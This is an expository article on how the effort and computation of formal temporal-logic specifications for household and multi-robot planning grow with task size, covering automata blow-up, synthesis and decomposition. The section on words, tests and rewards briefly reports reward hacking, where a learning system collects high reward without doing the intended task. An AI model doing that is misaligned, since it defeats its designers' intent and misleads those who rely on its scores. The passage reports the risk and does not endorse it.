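# How the cost of formal task specifications grows as tasks become more open-ended

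## What is a formal task specification, and what does one cost?

A formal task specification is a statement, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, of what a machine must do or must never do. Computer scientists developed such statements for circuits and programs, and roboticists later adopted them. The method appeals to roboticists because a program can compute, from a record of what a robot did, whether the robot did the task. Proposals to make general AI safe by proving that it meets a specification rely on the same idea, so they assume that someone can write the specification with a manageable amount of effort.

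Ordinary requests fall short of this standard in ways that are easy to miss. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* (Wayne, 2019) gives the example of a request for a "sorted" list, which doesn't specify what the items are or how to compare them. Stated exactly, a list l of integers is in ascending order if, for any two positions i and j, i < j implies l[i] ≤ l[j]. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets this specification. Specialists call a specification vacuous when trivial behaviour like this satisfies it. Requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input rules that program out.

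### Words, tests and rewards

When an instruction in words can be read in more than one way, whoever carries it out chooses the reading. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one programmer keeps one copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns [1, 3, 4], which also follows the instruction. A careful programmer would ask which result the client wants, but the typical language model in Lahiri's example keeps one copy of each number without asking.

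A test suite is a set of inputs with their expected outputs. One test, that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 3, 4], settles which reading is meant for that list. Tests are exact too, and Lahiri places them at the light end of a single spectrum of specifications. But a suite checks only finitely many inputs, while a proof covers all of them. Lahiri's general version of the second reading has two clauses. Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. For the same list, the answer [4, 3, 1, 1] still passes, since neither clause fixes the order of the result or rules out repeats.

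In reinforcement learning, a program tries out behaviour, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts towards behaviour with a high total. The designer can write the rule for these numbers by hand, or train a model on human demonstrations and ratings to produce them, which gives a learned reward. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) warn of reward hacking, where the program collects a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, notes that people's goals are often qualitative and hard to turn into numbers well. Unlike a specification, which gives a yes or no that a person can trace through the formula, a reward gives a degree, and the reasons behind a learned reward are usually hard to recover from the weights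 of a neural network. Some methods combine the two, such as reward machines, which are automata that give rewards as a task advances.

### From facts to formulas

A specification is built from yes-or-no facts, which logicians call atomic propositions because they do not break down into simpler ones. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the example "There is a cup on the table". A labelling function, in practice a sensor with software behind it, determines which of these facts are true at each moment. In their tutorial, a robot drives round a floor with a lab, a kitchen, an office and a patch of epoxy that it should avoid. As it leaves its charger for the kitchen, the labelling function yields first {lab, charger, wifi}, then {lab, wifi}, then {kitchen, wifi}. The logic operates only on this sequence of sets, so everything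 else, such as the colour of the walls or a person waving from a doorway, is left out.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Four do most of the work:

- Always, written G. G ¬b means that the robot is never in the bedroom.
- Eventually, written F. F t means that the cup is on the table at some moment, now or later.
- Next, written X. G(r → X d) means that whenever the doorbell rings, the robot is at the door one step later.
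- Until, written U. ¬p U u means that the robot does not pour until the cup is under the spout, and that the cup does get there.

Quartey (2026) points out in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that a step is a position in the sequence and has no fixed length in seconds. Deadlines therefore need a richer language, such as signal temporal logic. Standard LTL describes sequences that never end, while a version called LTLf describes finite ones and so suits errands. The distinction matters for "always". Quartey notes that a record of the robot staying out of the bedroom, however long, cannot establish G ¬b for an unbounded future; that requires a proof about the robot's behaviour.

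Software can translate any LTL formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the sequence one set of facts at a time and accepts or rejects it. For endless sequences, acceptance means passing through certain marked states infinitely often. Quartey's example is a visit to the kitchen and then to the fridge, F(k ∧ F f). Its automaton has three states: nothing done, kitchen visited, and task complete. It also accepts a robot that goes to the fridge first, then to the kitchen, then back to the fridge. Excluding the early fridge visit requires adding ¬f U k. An automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, though Tumova and colleagues say it is usually much smaller in practice.

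People use specifications for verification and synthesis. Verification proves that a finished system meets its specification. For example, given a robot's cleaning route and a map, it can show that the route never crosses the bedroom. Synthesis constructs behaviour from the specification, such as computing a route from the map that cleans every room except the bedroom. In the basic method that Tumova and colleagues describe, a program models the building as a finite set of places with moves between them and pairs every place with every state of the automaton. It then searches the resulting graph for a plan, which is a path that leads into a loop through an accepting state. If the search finds none, no plan in the model does the task.

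Quartey writes that a provably correct plan is correct only relative to its specification, the grounding that ties its symbols to real objects, and its model of what actions do. If someone asks for the red book in a room with two, following such a plan may still bring them the wrong one.

### Three tasks for a household robot

Task A is to bring a cup to the table. With t for "the cup is on the table", the formula is:

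F t

Task B is to collect n items in any order and never enter the bedroom while someone sleeps there. Let c₁ stand for "item 1 is in the basket", and so on up to cₙ, with s for "someone is asleep in the bedroom" and b for "the robot is in the bedroom":

F c₁ ∧ F c₂ ∧ … ∧ F cₙ ∧ G(s → ¬b)

Neither formula quite matches its English sentence. If a guest puts the cup on the table, A is true and the robot has nothing left to do, which most owners would welcome. The mismatches in B are more awkward. F c₁ ∧ F c₂ is true even if item 1 is back on the floor by the time item 2 reaches the basket. And if someone falls asleep in the bedroom while the robot is already there, the robot immediately violates G(s → ¬b), even though it didn't enter while anyone was asleep. A rule that covers only entering would be G ¬(¬b ∧ X(b ∧ s)), which forbids the robot from moving into the bedroom if someone is asleep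 there when it arrives. But that rule lets a robot already inside stay and keep vacuuming. The owner presumably wants it to leave quietly, but the specification will include that requirement only if someone thinks of the case.

Specialists also make mistakes with the notation. Manganaris and colleagues have an office robot that must never visit the conference room while it is busy. Their rule has the same shape as the one in B, but they write it without brackets, in effect as G busy → ¬room. By the usual convention the G then covers only "busy", so the formula means that if the room is busy for ever, the robot is not in it now. Tumova and colleagues want their robot to keep off the epoxy, which is G ¬epoxy, but they write ¬G epoxy, which only rules out the robot being on the epoxy at every moment. Both are plainly slips, and a reader can tell from the surrounding text what was intended, but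 a planner has only the formula.

Task C is to keep the house in good order. The temporal part is easy. If o means "the house is in good order", "keep" could mean that o is always true, G o, or, more reasonably, that o becomes true again and again, G F o. Either formula is shorter than B, and all the difficulty is in defining o. No sensor detects "good order", and no agreed list of facts defines it. "The house" is nearly as vague, since it may or may not include the insides of drawers and a teenager's desk.

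Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022), in *Housekeep*, a simulated tidying test for robots, say that defining the goal by hand would mean writing a rule for where every object can or cannot go. They instead had 372 participants spend a total of 1,633 hours sorting the possible places for 268 kinds of object in 17 kinds of room, with ten answers for each pairing of object and room. They counted a place as correct when more than half of the annotators chose it. Even after they kept only the eight answers in every ten that agreed most, agreement was fair to moderate on the standard scale for about 90 per cent of the data. People agreed best about tools and stationery and poorly about fruit, medicines and packaged food.

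*Break Out the Silverware* (2025) found similar results when annotators looked at photographs of real kitchens and picked the container most likely to hold an item. Their agreement was 0.49 for bottle openers and 0.27 for Tupperware, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators were guessing about someone else's kitchen, so the figures combine differences of taste with ignorance of that kitchen, which a robot in a new home would share at first.

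A household can settle part of this by writing down its own rules. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes "tidy the room" a scorable task by giving the robot a written household memory, which specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste, and by scoring the result against a list of subtasks that the robot never sees. In effect, this replaces C with a long version of B. The best system scored 15.4 per cent across the benchmark's four open-ended scenarios, but the low score does not measure how hard the specification was to write, because most of the problems the researchers identified in such episodes concerned movement and execution.

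Even with a complete list of places, C would be unfinished, because order competes with other things people care about. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a hallway with water on the floor and a crying woman crouched against the wall. Mopping the floor protects people from a fall, while comforting the woman meets a different need, and the researchers hold that neither choice is simply correct. Their 8,707 scenes are synthetic, so they show that such conflicts are easy to construct but not how often they occur in real homes.

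### Five dimensions of open-endedness

Herbert Simon tried to distinguish tasks like B from tasks like C in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). His first criterion for a well-structured problem is that it has a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply that test. A and B meet this criterion, given working sensors, but C does not. Simon also considered the boundary vague and dependent on the problem solver's abilities. A task can become much more open-ended while its test stays completely definite, which is a reason to split open-endedness into parts that researchers can measure separately.

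| Dimension | In the household | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| More required events | Thirty items to collect instead of three | Propositions and clauses in the formula |
| Longer relevant history | Return each item to wherever it was last Monday | States the automaton needs |
| A larger world or more agents | A second floor, three residents and a dog | States in the model of the house |
| More exceptions | Stay out of the bedroom, unless the smoke alarm sounds or the sleeper calls | Conditions, and pairs of conditions that can clash |
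| Success terms that no sensor or agreed definition settles | "Good order", "quietly" | Disagreement among competent judges |

One dimension can change without affecting the others. Suppose the house has ten places, and the robot and three residents can each be in any of them. The model then has 10⁴, or 10,000, joint arrangements, compared with ten for the robot alone, but the formula for B is unchanged. Adding the smoke-alarm exception gives G((s ∧ ¬a) → ¬b), where a means "the alarm is sounding". This makes the formula slightly longer but doesn't change the floor plan. Exceptions tend to lead to further exceptions, such as one for testing the alarm.

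More events, history, residents or exceptions make a specification bigger. Success terms with unsettled meanings, such as "good order", raise a different problem, because it is unclear whether there is a fact to write down at all, and a faster computer doesn't help with that. Manganaris and colleagues include abstract concepts among the things that present specification languages represent poorly. They also observe that correct and comprehensive specifications become harder to define as the ability to model the system declines, so a larger and less predictable world can make a specification harder to write as well as increase the computation it requires.

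### Four kinds of cost

Computation is the easiest cost to measure. It is the time and memory a machine needs to translate the formula, pair the automaton with the model and search the result. Writing effort is the time people spend writing the formula, choosing its propositions, and building the labelling function and the model of the world. The formula may take the least time of these. Quartey notes that building and maintaining such representations across varied environments has traditionally taken substantial engineering.

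Errors in a specification are a separate cost, because proving that code matches the specification doesn't remove them. Wayne distinguishes verification, which shows that code matches its specification, from validation, which shows that the specification is what the client wants. Lahiri reports a validation failure in which a language model wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements common to two lists, and expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, but didn't require every shared element to appear in the result, so an empty list satisfied it. Changing a one-way implication to a two-way one fixed the specification.

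The remaining work is checking and maintenance. Somebody has to find such mistakes, and Lahiri argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is right, though users have limited time and may not have fully worked out what they want. The work also recurs, because a new lodger or a rearranged kitchen can make last year's labelling function wrong even if the formula stays the same.

The four costs need not rise together. Going from three items to thirty in task B takes a person a minute of typing, but the automaton may have to distinguish vastly more stages of progress. In task C, G F o has a tiny automaton, and nearly all the work is in deciding what o means and finding out whether the household agrees. The length of the formula is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the specification. Partial verification is also an option. Wayne's example is a proof that a program never crashes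 or accepts the wrong password, which leaves other requirements unproved. A household could likewise insist on a proof of the bedroom rule and leave the tidying to trial and complaint.

No single study measures all four costs along all five dimensions. Researchers in temporal-logic planning count states and seconds, mostly for formulas whose propositions they take as given. Software engineers record the hours spent on verified systems, usually ones whose purpose nobody disputed. Researchers who build household benchmarks measure disagreement about success and seldom write a formula. Any overall estimate has to combine these results, and it will be weak because the tasks differ as well as the methods. The missing experiment would make one task more open-ended along one dimension at a time and measure all four costs.

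## How fast do automata grow as a temporal-logic task gets longer?

Theorists can do part of that missing experiment mathematically. For two of the five dimensions, more required events and a longer relevant history, the natural measure is the number of states in the automaton. Mathematicians have proved how many states it needs for several families of formulas. The number ranges from one more than the number of events to figures too large to write out, and two formulas of the same length can need very different numbers of states.

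### From formula to automaton

A translator splits each temporal operator into a part about the present step and a part about the rest of the sequence:

- F φ means φ ∨ X F φ. Either φ holds now, or it still has to happen.
- G φ means φ ∧ X G φ. It holds now and must go on holding.
- φ U ψ means ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)). Either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the wait continues.

At each step the program fills in the facts that hold, simplifies, and removes the X from what is left. The resulting formula describes the rest of the sequence and identifies the automaton's next state. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026), which presents a program for building controllers from LTL, describes the label on each state as "what remains to be satisfied from here onward". *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) extends a tool for finite sequences that also uses formulas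 as its states.

For task B with two items, the automaton starts in the state F c₁ ∧ F c₂. If item 1 arrives in the basket first, F c₂ remains. If item 2 arrives first, F c₁ remains. Once both have arrived, neither clause remains. So there are four states, one for each set of items still missing. The bedroom rule G(s → ¬b) carries over unchanged after every step that obeys it. A step that breaks it makes the whole formula false, and no later step can make it true again, so one extra rejecting state covers all such cases.

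For infinite sequences, the remaining formula isn't always enough to tell whether the task is satisfied. After every step, what remains of G F o ("the house is in good order again and again") is still G F o, so the remaining formula is the same for a robot that tidies daily and one that never tidies. The automaton therefore needs a second state, which it enters whenever o holds, and it accepts only sequences that enter this state infinitely often.

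### Why the worst case is doubly exponential

The number of states grows faster when later events determine which earlier event matters. Suppose the robot must at some point be in the kitchen and then, exactly three steps later, at the fridge, written F(k ∧ X X X f). A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves from one state, and it accepts a sequence if some choice of moves leads to acceptance. It needs five states for this task, because at each kitchen visit it can either keep waiting or start counting the three steps. A deterministic automaton has exactly one move from each state for each set of facts, so it has to record which of the last three steps were kitchen visits. This takes eight states, plus one for success. With a gap of ten steps, the nondeterministic automaton needs 12 states and the deterministic one needs 1,025.

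The general bounds follow the same pattern. A formula of length n has at most n subformulas, and a state of the nondeterministic automaton is, roughly, a set of subformulas that the rest of the sequence must satisfy, so there are up to 2^O(n) states, where O(n) stands for some fixed multiple of n. A deterministic automaton must track every state the nondeterministic one could be in, so its state is a set of such sets, and the bound becomes 2^(2^O(n)). Kupferman and Rosenberg (2010), in *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata*, set out this two-step argument and proved that the bound cannot be improved in general. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) also gives one exponential for nondeterministic automata and two for deterministic ones in LTLf, where sequences are finite.

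A door with a keypad shows how a formula can force the double exponential. The keypad has two keys, a and b, and every code is n presses long. Residents register as many codes as they like, and # marks the start of each registration. Later a visitor presses $ and enters a code, once. The door should open if somebody registered that code earlier. The core of the formula is:

F(# ∧ ⋀ᵢ [(Xⁱ a ∧ F($ ∧ Xⁱ a)) ∨ (Xⁱ b ∧ F($ ∧ Xⁱ b))])

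Here i runs from 1 to n, ⋀ᵢ joins the n clauses with "and", and Xⁱ means i steps later. The formula means that some registration has the same key as the visitor in every position.

Suppose a deterministic automaton could reach the same state after two different sets of registrations. If the visitor then entered a code that belongs to only one of the sets, the automaton would give the same verdict in both cases, and one verdict would be wrong. So each set needs its own state. There are 2ⁿ codes of n keys and hence 2^(2ⁿ) sets. The automaton therefore needs at least 256 states for three-key codes, about 4.3 billion for five-key codes, and a 309-digit number of states for ten-key codes.

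Written this way, the formula's length grows with the square of n, because Xⁱ takes i symbols. This fits the weaker bound from Kupferman and Vardi (2005), 2^(2^Ω(√n)), where Ω means "at least some fixed multiple of". Kupferman and Rosenberg found shorter formulas, which removed the square root from the bound. One of these formulas puts a short binary address before each letter, so it doesn't need a long run of X's to reach that letter. Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017), in *mochart10 fixes*, had to correct the published formulas before adding them to Spot, a widely used translator.

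The keypad argument compares only finite sequences, so it applies to LTLf as well. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) proves that the translation stays doubly exponential even for automata that may guess only where they can settle each guess from the past alone.

A household robot will probably never have to handle this formula, but it will have to handle milder versions of the same problem. For example, "Return each item to wherever it was last Monday" requires a record of where every item was. With ten possible places, there are 10¹⁰ possible records for ten items and 10³⁰ for thirty.

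### Ordered and unordered errands

For tasks like B, the exact number of states is known. In *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas*, Cichoń, Czubak and Jasiński computed the smallest possible Büchi automaton, the usual kind for endless sequences, for several common formulas. If a robot must visit n places in a fixed order, F(p₁ ∧ F(p₂ ∧ …)), the automaton needs n + 1 states, one for each stage of progress. If the robot can visit them in any order, F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ, it needs 2ⁿ states. For ten places that is 11 states against 1,024, and for the thirty items mentioned earlier it is 31 against more than a billion.

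These sizes are minimums, even for automata that can guess. For each set of places, a robot can visit that set first and the remaining places afterwards. If an automaton for the free order had fewer than 2ⁿ states, two different sets, S and T, would lead to the same state at the changeover. One of them, say T, contains a place that S lacks. The automaton would then accept a trip that visits S first and then only the places outside T, even though the robot never visits the missing place.

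Cichoń and his co-authors also prove a general rule for tasks in between. If the places form several separate lists, each with its own internal order, the automaton needs (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)… states, where n₁, n₂ and so on are the lengths of the lists. For twenty errands the rule gives:

| Arrangement of the twenty errands | States needed |
|---|---|
| One list of twenty in order | 21 |
| Two lists of ten | 121 |
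| Four lists of five | 1,296 |
| Ten lists of two | 59,049 |
| No order at all | 1,048,576 |

Every formula used for this table has twenty propositions, twenty F's and nineteen ∧'s, and only the placement of the brackets differs. The automaton's size therefore depends far more on the task's shape than on its length, and it grows with the number of orders in which the formula allows the propositions to be satisfied.

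Giving a robot twenty errands to do in any order takes about 50,000 times as many states as giving it the same errands in a fixed order, even though the any-order request asks less of the robot. Endless repetition takes far fewer states. If the robot must visit each of n rooms again and again, G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₙ, the automaton needs only n + 1 states. It can wait for room 1, then room 2, and so on round the list, ignoring visits out of turn, because every room must be visited again.

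Imposing an order that the owner doesn't need could shrink the automaton for task B, but the planner would lose the freedom to choose the shortest route, which is often the reason for leaving the order open. For many purposes, it is better to record whether each part of the task is done than to list every combination. A checklist with twenty boxes has 1,048,576 possible states, but a program that only watches whether the robot has finished needs just twenty bits. The number of states becomes a problem when a program has to search through them, and it multiplies further when a planner also pairs them with positions on a map.

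Translators can produce automata with more states than necessary. For a formula with two ordered lists of three events, 16 states suffice, but Cichoń and his co-authors got 25 from the translator LTL2BA and 31 from Spot.

### When the environment moves too

Synthesis is harder than translation when something other than the robot controls part of what happens. Researchers treat it as a game in which, at each step, the environment chooses the facts it controls, such as whether the doorbell rings, and the system chooses its own, such as whether the robot is at the door. The system wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the formula, and a specification is realisable if the system has a strategy that wins against every environment. "Be at the door one step after the bell rings, and at no other time" is realisable, because the robot only has to remember whether the bell rang one step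 earlier. "Be at the door one step before the bell rings, and at no other time" is not, because the robot would have to predict the ring.

The game normally needs a deterministic automaton. A nondeterministic one might have to guess which kitchen visit will count, and the right guess might depend on what the environment does after the robot has already acted. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in that class and takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. De Giacomo and Vardi later proved the same for LTLf. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) say in *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* that building the automaton is the main obstacle for finite sequences too. Researchers keep developing new translations, and *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) makes the simpler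 methods for finite sequences available for full LTL, but the worst case is still doubly exponential.

Another response is to restrict the language. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed in 2006 that synthesis becomes much cheaper for a fragment called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment keeps its promises, the system keeps its own". Each side's promises may include a condition on the starting state, rules about what can follow what in a single step, and a list of things that must happen again and again:

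(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ)

The algorithm works directly on the N joint settings of the variables, without building a set-of-sets automaton. It finds the settings from which the system can guarantee that either it reaches its next goal or the environment violates an assumption. It discards settings that fail for even one goal and repeats until nothing changes. This takes three nested loops of at most about N rounds each, so the running time grows as N³.

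That bound is polynomial in N, but N is itself exponential in the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion settings, and each further variable doubles N and multiplies the time bound by eight. Task B requires each item i to reach the basket at some point, but not repeatedly, so the specifier adds a memory variable mᵢ that switches on when cᵢ first holds and stays on, and then requires G F mᵢ. With n items, these variables multiply N by 2ⁿ, so the first exponential remains even though GR(1) removes the second.

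### Do real specifications reach the worst case?

The specifications that people write for verification are mostly simple. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) collected 555 of them, on subjects from hardware protocols to avionics and databases. They came from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and students on a graduate course. Eight patterns covered 511 of them (92 per cent). The most common pattern, with 245 examples, was response, G(p → F q), which means "whenever p happens, q follows". Response, "always p" and "never p" together covered about 80 per cent of all the specifications. Each of these three patterns, taken alone, needs an automaton of one or two states.

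However, Li et al. say that large conjunctions of such small formulas are common in practice, and conjunction is what makes the automaton for the free-order errands so large. The splicing argument also works for response rules. If ten different bells must each eventually be answered, the automaton has to track which ones are still unanswered, and this takes at least 1,024 states.

People may also want to write more complex specifications than the survey shows. Dwyer and colleagues give the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. Writing this rule in LTL takes five nested untils. The automaton is small because it only steps through a short chain of stages, but few people could write the formula correctly. The researchers also compared specifications that they and their associates wrote before and after they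 had the pattern catalogue. The share that applied only to part of a run, as the lift rule does, rose from 5 to 33 per cent. The samples were small (165 and 139) and came from the same circle of people. Still, the specifications in the survey are probably simple partly because the notation is difficult.

Measured automata also tend to be much smaller than the bounds. *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2020) reports that the exponential gap between deterministic and nondeterministic automata often does not appear once a program merges equivalent states. Tools for building deterministic automata even outperform those with lower theoretical complexity, as *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning* had noted a year earlier. But the automata did grow when the system could not observe some of the facts, since the automaton then had to allow for every value those facts might have. In two of the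 benchmark families, the construction could not finish once the size parameter passed 8 in one and 6 in the other.

The broadest test of synthesis programs is SYNTCOMP, an annual competition. Its 2025 LTL synthesis track had 1,586 specifications, and each program had an hour and 160 gigabytes of memory for each one. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297, and SemML came second with 1,295. Křetínský and colleagues reran the benchmarks (1,585 by their count) with an improved version of SemML and a 30-minute limit. It decided whether a controller exists in 1,412 cases, and in 1,375 it produced a circuit that either implements the controller or proves that none exists. All four programs in their comparison solved 924 of the benchmarks in under ten seconds, while another 128 remained unsolved by any of them.

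SemML can solve the game without building the whole automaton. It constructs states on demand, checks whether those built so far are enough to decide the game, and uses machine learning on the labels to choose which states to explore next. Since a winning strategy often visits only a small part of a doubly exponential automaton, SemML may never need to build the rest.

Language models now do better still. In *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues (2026) gave the competition's specifications to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, and asked it for a circuit in the hardware language Verilog. A model checker, which examines every possible run of the circuit, then either proved the circuit correct or returned a run that broke the specification, in which case GPT-5.5 tried again. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications at the first attempt and 1,467, or 92 per cent, after two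 rounds of corrections. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, it solved 123. The worst-case theorem still holds, but a good guess followed by a check avoids the construction that makes most of these cases computationally demanding.

One of their examples is another form of task B. A detector receives signals from 27 clients and must raise its output whenever all of them have reported since it last did so. The circuit stores 27 bits, which can take 134,217,728 values, yet the Verilog is about twenty lines long. Its core adds each new report to a checklist of those already seen. For 28 clients, only the numbers in the code would change.

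The competition scores are therefore a poor guide to how cost grows. The benchmarks also include the same detector with nine smaller numbers of clients, so the share solved depends partly on which sizes the organisers chose. A more direct test is to ask for one design that works for any n. No algorithm can solve that problem in general, but Schmitt and colleagues tested language models on 57 families of specifications. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each found a design for 35 of them, and Gemini reached 38 with feedback. The researchers could check those designs only one value of n at a time, up to the largest in the competition, so the designs are unproven for larger values.

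## What does a larger world add when robots plan from temporal logic?

Product construction, the basic planning method from the first section, searches pairs of a world state and an automaton state. The number of pairs is the number of world states times the number of automaton states, so a larger map multiplies the work the formula already requires. Each extra robot multiplies the number of world states again.

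Suppose three robots share ten errands, in any order, in a building with 100 locations. Tracking the errands takes an automaton with 1,024 states. The robots have 100³, or a million, joint arrangements, so the product of the two has 1,024,000,000 states. If each robot can stay put or step to one of up to four neighbouring locations, each state has up to 125 transitions, and the full graph has up to about 128 billion. A fourth robot raises the number of states to 102.4 billion. If the plan also depends on ten doors that may be open or shut, the number of states grows by another factor of 1,024.

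Georgios Fainekos, Hadas Kress-Gazit and George Pappas, who brought temporal logic to mobile robots, started with a much smaller problem. Their 2005 paper on motion planning covered tasks such as visiting regions in sequence. With one robot, the world is only as large as the map. In 2007 they let the plan depend on what the robot's sensors detected, and in 2009 they published a reactive version that used the restricted language GR(1). Other researchers gave a single formula to a whole team of robots, and the size of the product of all the robots' maps became the main obstacle.

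### Sampling the product

A planner can search the product without building it. The method in Kantaros and Zavlanos's *Sampling-Based Optimal Control Synthesis for Multi-Robot Systems under Global Temporal Tasks* (2017) grows a tree from the robots' starting positions. It repeatedly picks an arrangement already in the tree, picks a move for every robot, and adds the result if the automaton allows it. When the tree reaches an accepting state, the path from the root to that state is a plan. The method produced optimal plans for products with billions of states, about the size of the three-robot example.

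*STyLuS* (Kantaros and Zavlanos, 2018) made the choices less random. The program first deletes automaton transitions that can never happen, such as one that needs a robot in two places at once. It then favours parts of the tree that are closer to acceptance, and moves that follow the shortest paths towards it. In the largest test, 200 robots each had a map of 10,000 locations and the automaton had 21 states, which gives a product of about 10⁸⁰¹ states. The program found a first plan in about 35 minutes on a computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, and its trees held 728 nodes. With a 59-state automaton, the same fleet took about 78 minutes. Two general-purpose model checkers, NuSMV and nuXmv, performed comparably on small problems but could not build the model for one robot with 10,000 densely connected locations.

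So the number of product states is a poor measure of difficulty when a plan needs to involve only a few of them. The tests were also fairly easy for the method, because the researchers generated most of the maps at random and let the robots wait anywhere. When the robots could not wait, the run time for a problem with ten robots and 100 locations each rose from 1.1 to 17.7 seconds.

Unlike a full search, sampling may return a poor plan at first. In a nine-robot problem, another five and a half hours of search shortened the opening part of the plan from 415 to 315 metres. More seriously, sampling cannot show that a task is impossible, whereas a full search can. Sampling will almost surely find a plan eventually if one exists, but however long it has run without finding one, a plan may still exist.

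The user must supply a map divided into locations and a formula that says which robots go where. The temporal part of the 200-robot formula has only eight conditions, in clauses such as "ξ₁ holds again and again". The automaton stayed at 21 states because the temporal structure of the task did not grow with the fleet. Each condition is itself a formula about robots and regions. In a ten-robot problem, ξ₁ means that robot 1 is in region 100, robot 8 is in region 20, 90 or 11, and robot 9 is in region 1, 10, 25 or 35. For more than 100 robots, the full formulas contain thousands of operators and propositions. For a real mission, somebody would have to write those symbols or a program to generate them, and the run times don't include that work.

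### Splitting the formula

Sampling helps with a large world, but the program still has to build the automaton first. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) cites a task of collecting five keys and opening five doors. Translating the task specification into an automaton alone took about half an hour on a laptop, even though the automaton had only 65 states.

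Their remedy is a hierarchy of short LTLf formulas, in which a formula at one level can use a whole formula from the level below as a single proposition. "Do the bin errand and the document errand, in either order" becomes F φ₁ ∧ F φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ describe the errands, and each formula gets its own automaton. They tested this with six robots in a simulated office. The bin errand is to empty a paper bin and return it. The document errand is to deliver papers to three desks without crossing public areas. The meeting-room errand is to photograph three rooms, carry a confidential document and guide a visitor. For comparison, they gave single "flat" formulas to an earlier planner by Schillinger, Bürger and Dimarogonas, and allowed both planners an hour.

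| Task | States, one flat formula | States, hierarchy in total | Run time, flat | Run time, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin | 17 | 12 | 14 s | 5 s |
| Documents | 56 | 20 | 40 s | 7 s |
| Meeting rooms | 180 | 30 | over 1 hour | 15 s |
| Bin and documents | 868 | 36 | over 1 hour | 16 s |
| Bin and meeting rooms | 2,555 | 46 | over 1 hour | 48 s |
| Documents and meeting rooms | 6,056 | 54 | over 1 hour | 43 s |
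| All three | not built in 1 hour | 70 | over 1 hour | 90 s |

When two errands can be done in either order, the flat automaton for both has 868 states, nearly the product of the separate automata's sizes (17 × 56 = 952). In the hierarchy the sizes add instead. The two errands need 12 and 20 states and the top formula F φ₁ ∧ F φ₂ needs four, which gives the 36 in the table. The benefit disappeared when Luo and Liu merged the lower formulas of the three-errand task back together step by step. At 105 states in total, seven of 20 runs exceeded the one-hour limit, and at 261 states the planner timed out.

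Their planner also keeps the number of states from multiplying with each added robot. Like the earlier planner, it plans for one robot at a time and passes the unfinished part of the task to the next. For a single formula, the graph then needs one copy of the map-and-automaton product per robot. The three-robot example would shrink from a billion states to 3 × 100 × 1,024, or 307,200. With 30 robots, planning the hardest office task took about 200 seconds. But the robots have to work independently, so two of them cannot carry a sofa together. The speed also depends on search shortcuts, which cut the planning time for the two-robot document errand from 1,037 seconds to 4 but remove the guarantee of finding a plan whenever one exists.

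In *Decomposition-based Hierarchical Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) allow robots to cooperate, such as when two robots load furniture in a supermarket. For that task, using a hierarchy cut the automata from 387 states to 33 and the run time from 126 seconds to 19. For another task, whose stages come in a fixed order, the hierarchy needed 20 states and a single flat automaton needed only 12. The size of an automaton for ordered stages is already the sum of the stages' sizes, so splitting it only adds overhead.

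Whoever writes the specification has to work out the hierarchy. Luo and Liu wrote theirs by hand from the task descriptions, and list automatic conversion from flat formulas as an open problem. A hierarchical specification isn't always shorter than a flat one. The three-errand office task takes 111 operators in the hierarchy and 79 in the flat version, partly because the rules about public areas and cameras recur in each errand they apply to.

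Hierarchical formulas seem easier to read than flat ones. Luo and Liu recruited 25 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, dropped five whose answers showed little grasp of the logic, and asked the rest to match formulas to English instructions. They chose correctly 86.3 per cent of the time for hierarchical formulas and 65.0 per cent for flat ones. The study used small block-sorting tasks and did not test how well people write formulas.

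The two versions also differ slightly in meaning. To put a before b, a flat formula usually forbids b until a has happened, as in ¬b U a. The hierarchical formulas tend to use F(a ∧ F b), which allows b to happen before a as well, as in the fridge example in the first section. Some of the saving may therefore come from a weaker requirement. Luo and colleagues answer that ordinary instructions seldom specify which kind of order applies. That's probably true, but a person who cares about the difference would have to notice that the hierarchical formulas don't enforce the stricter order.

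### Restricting the logic

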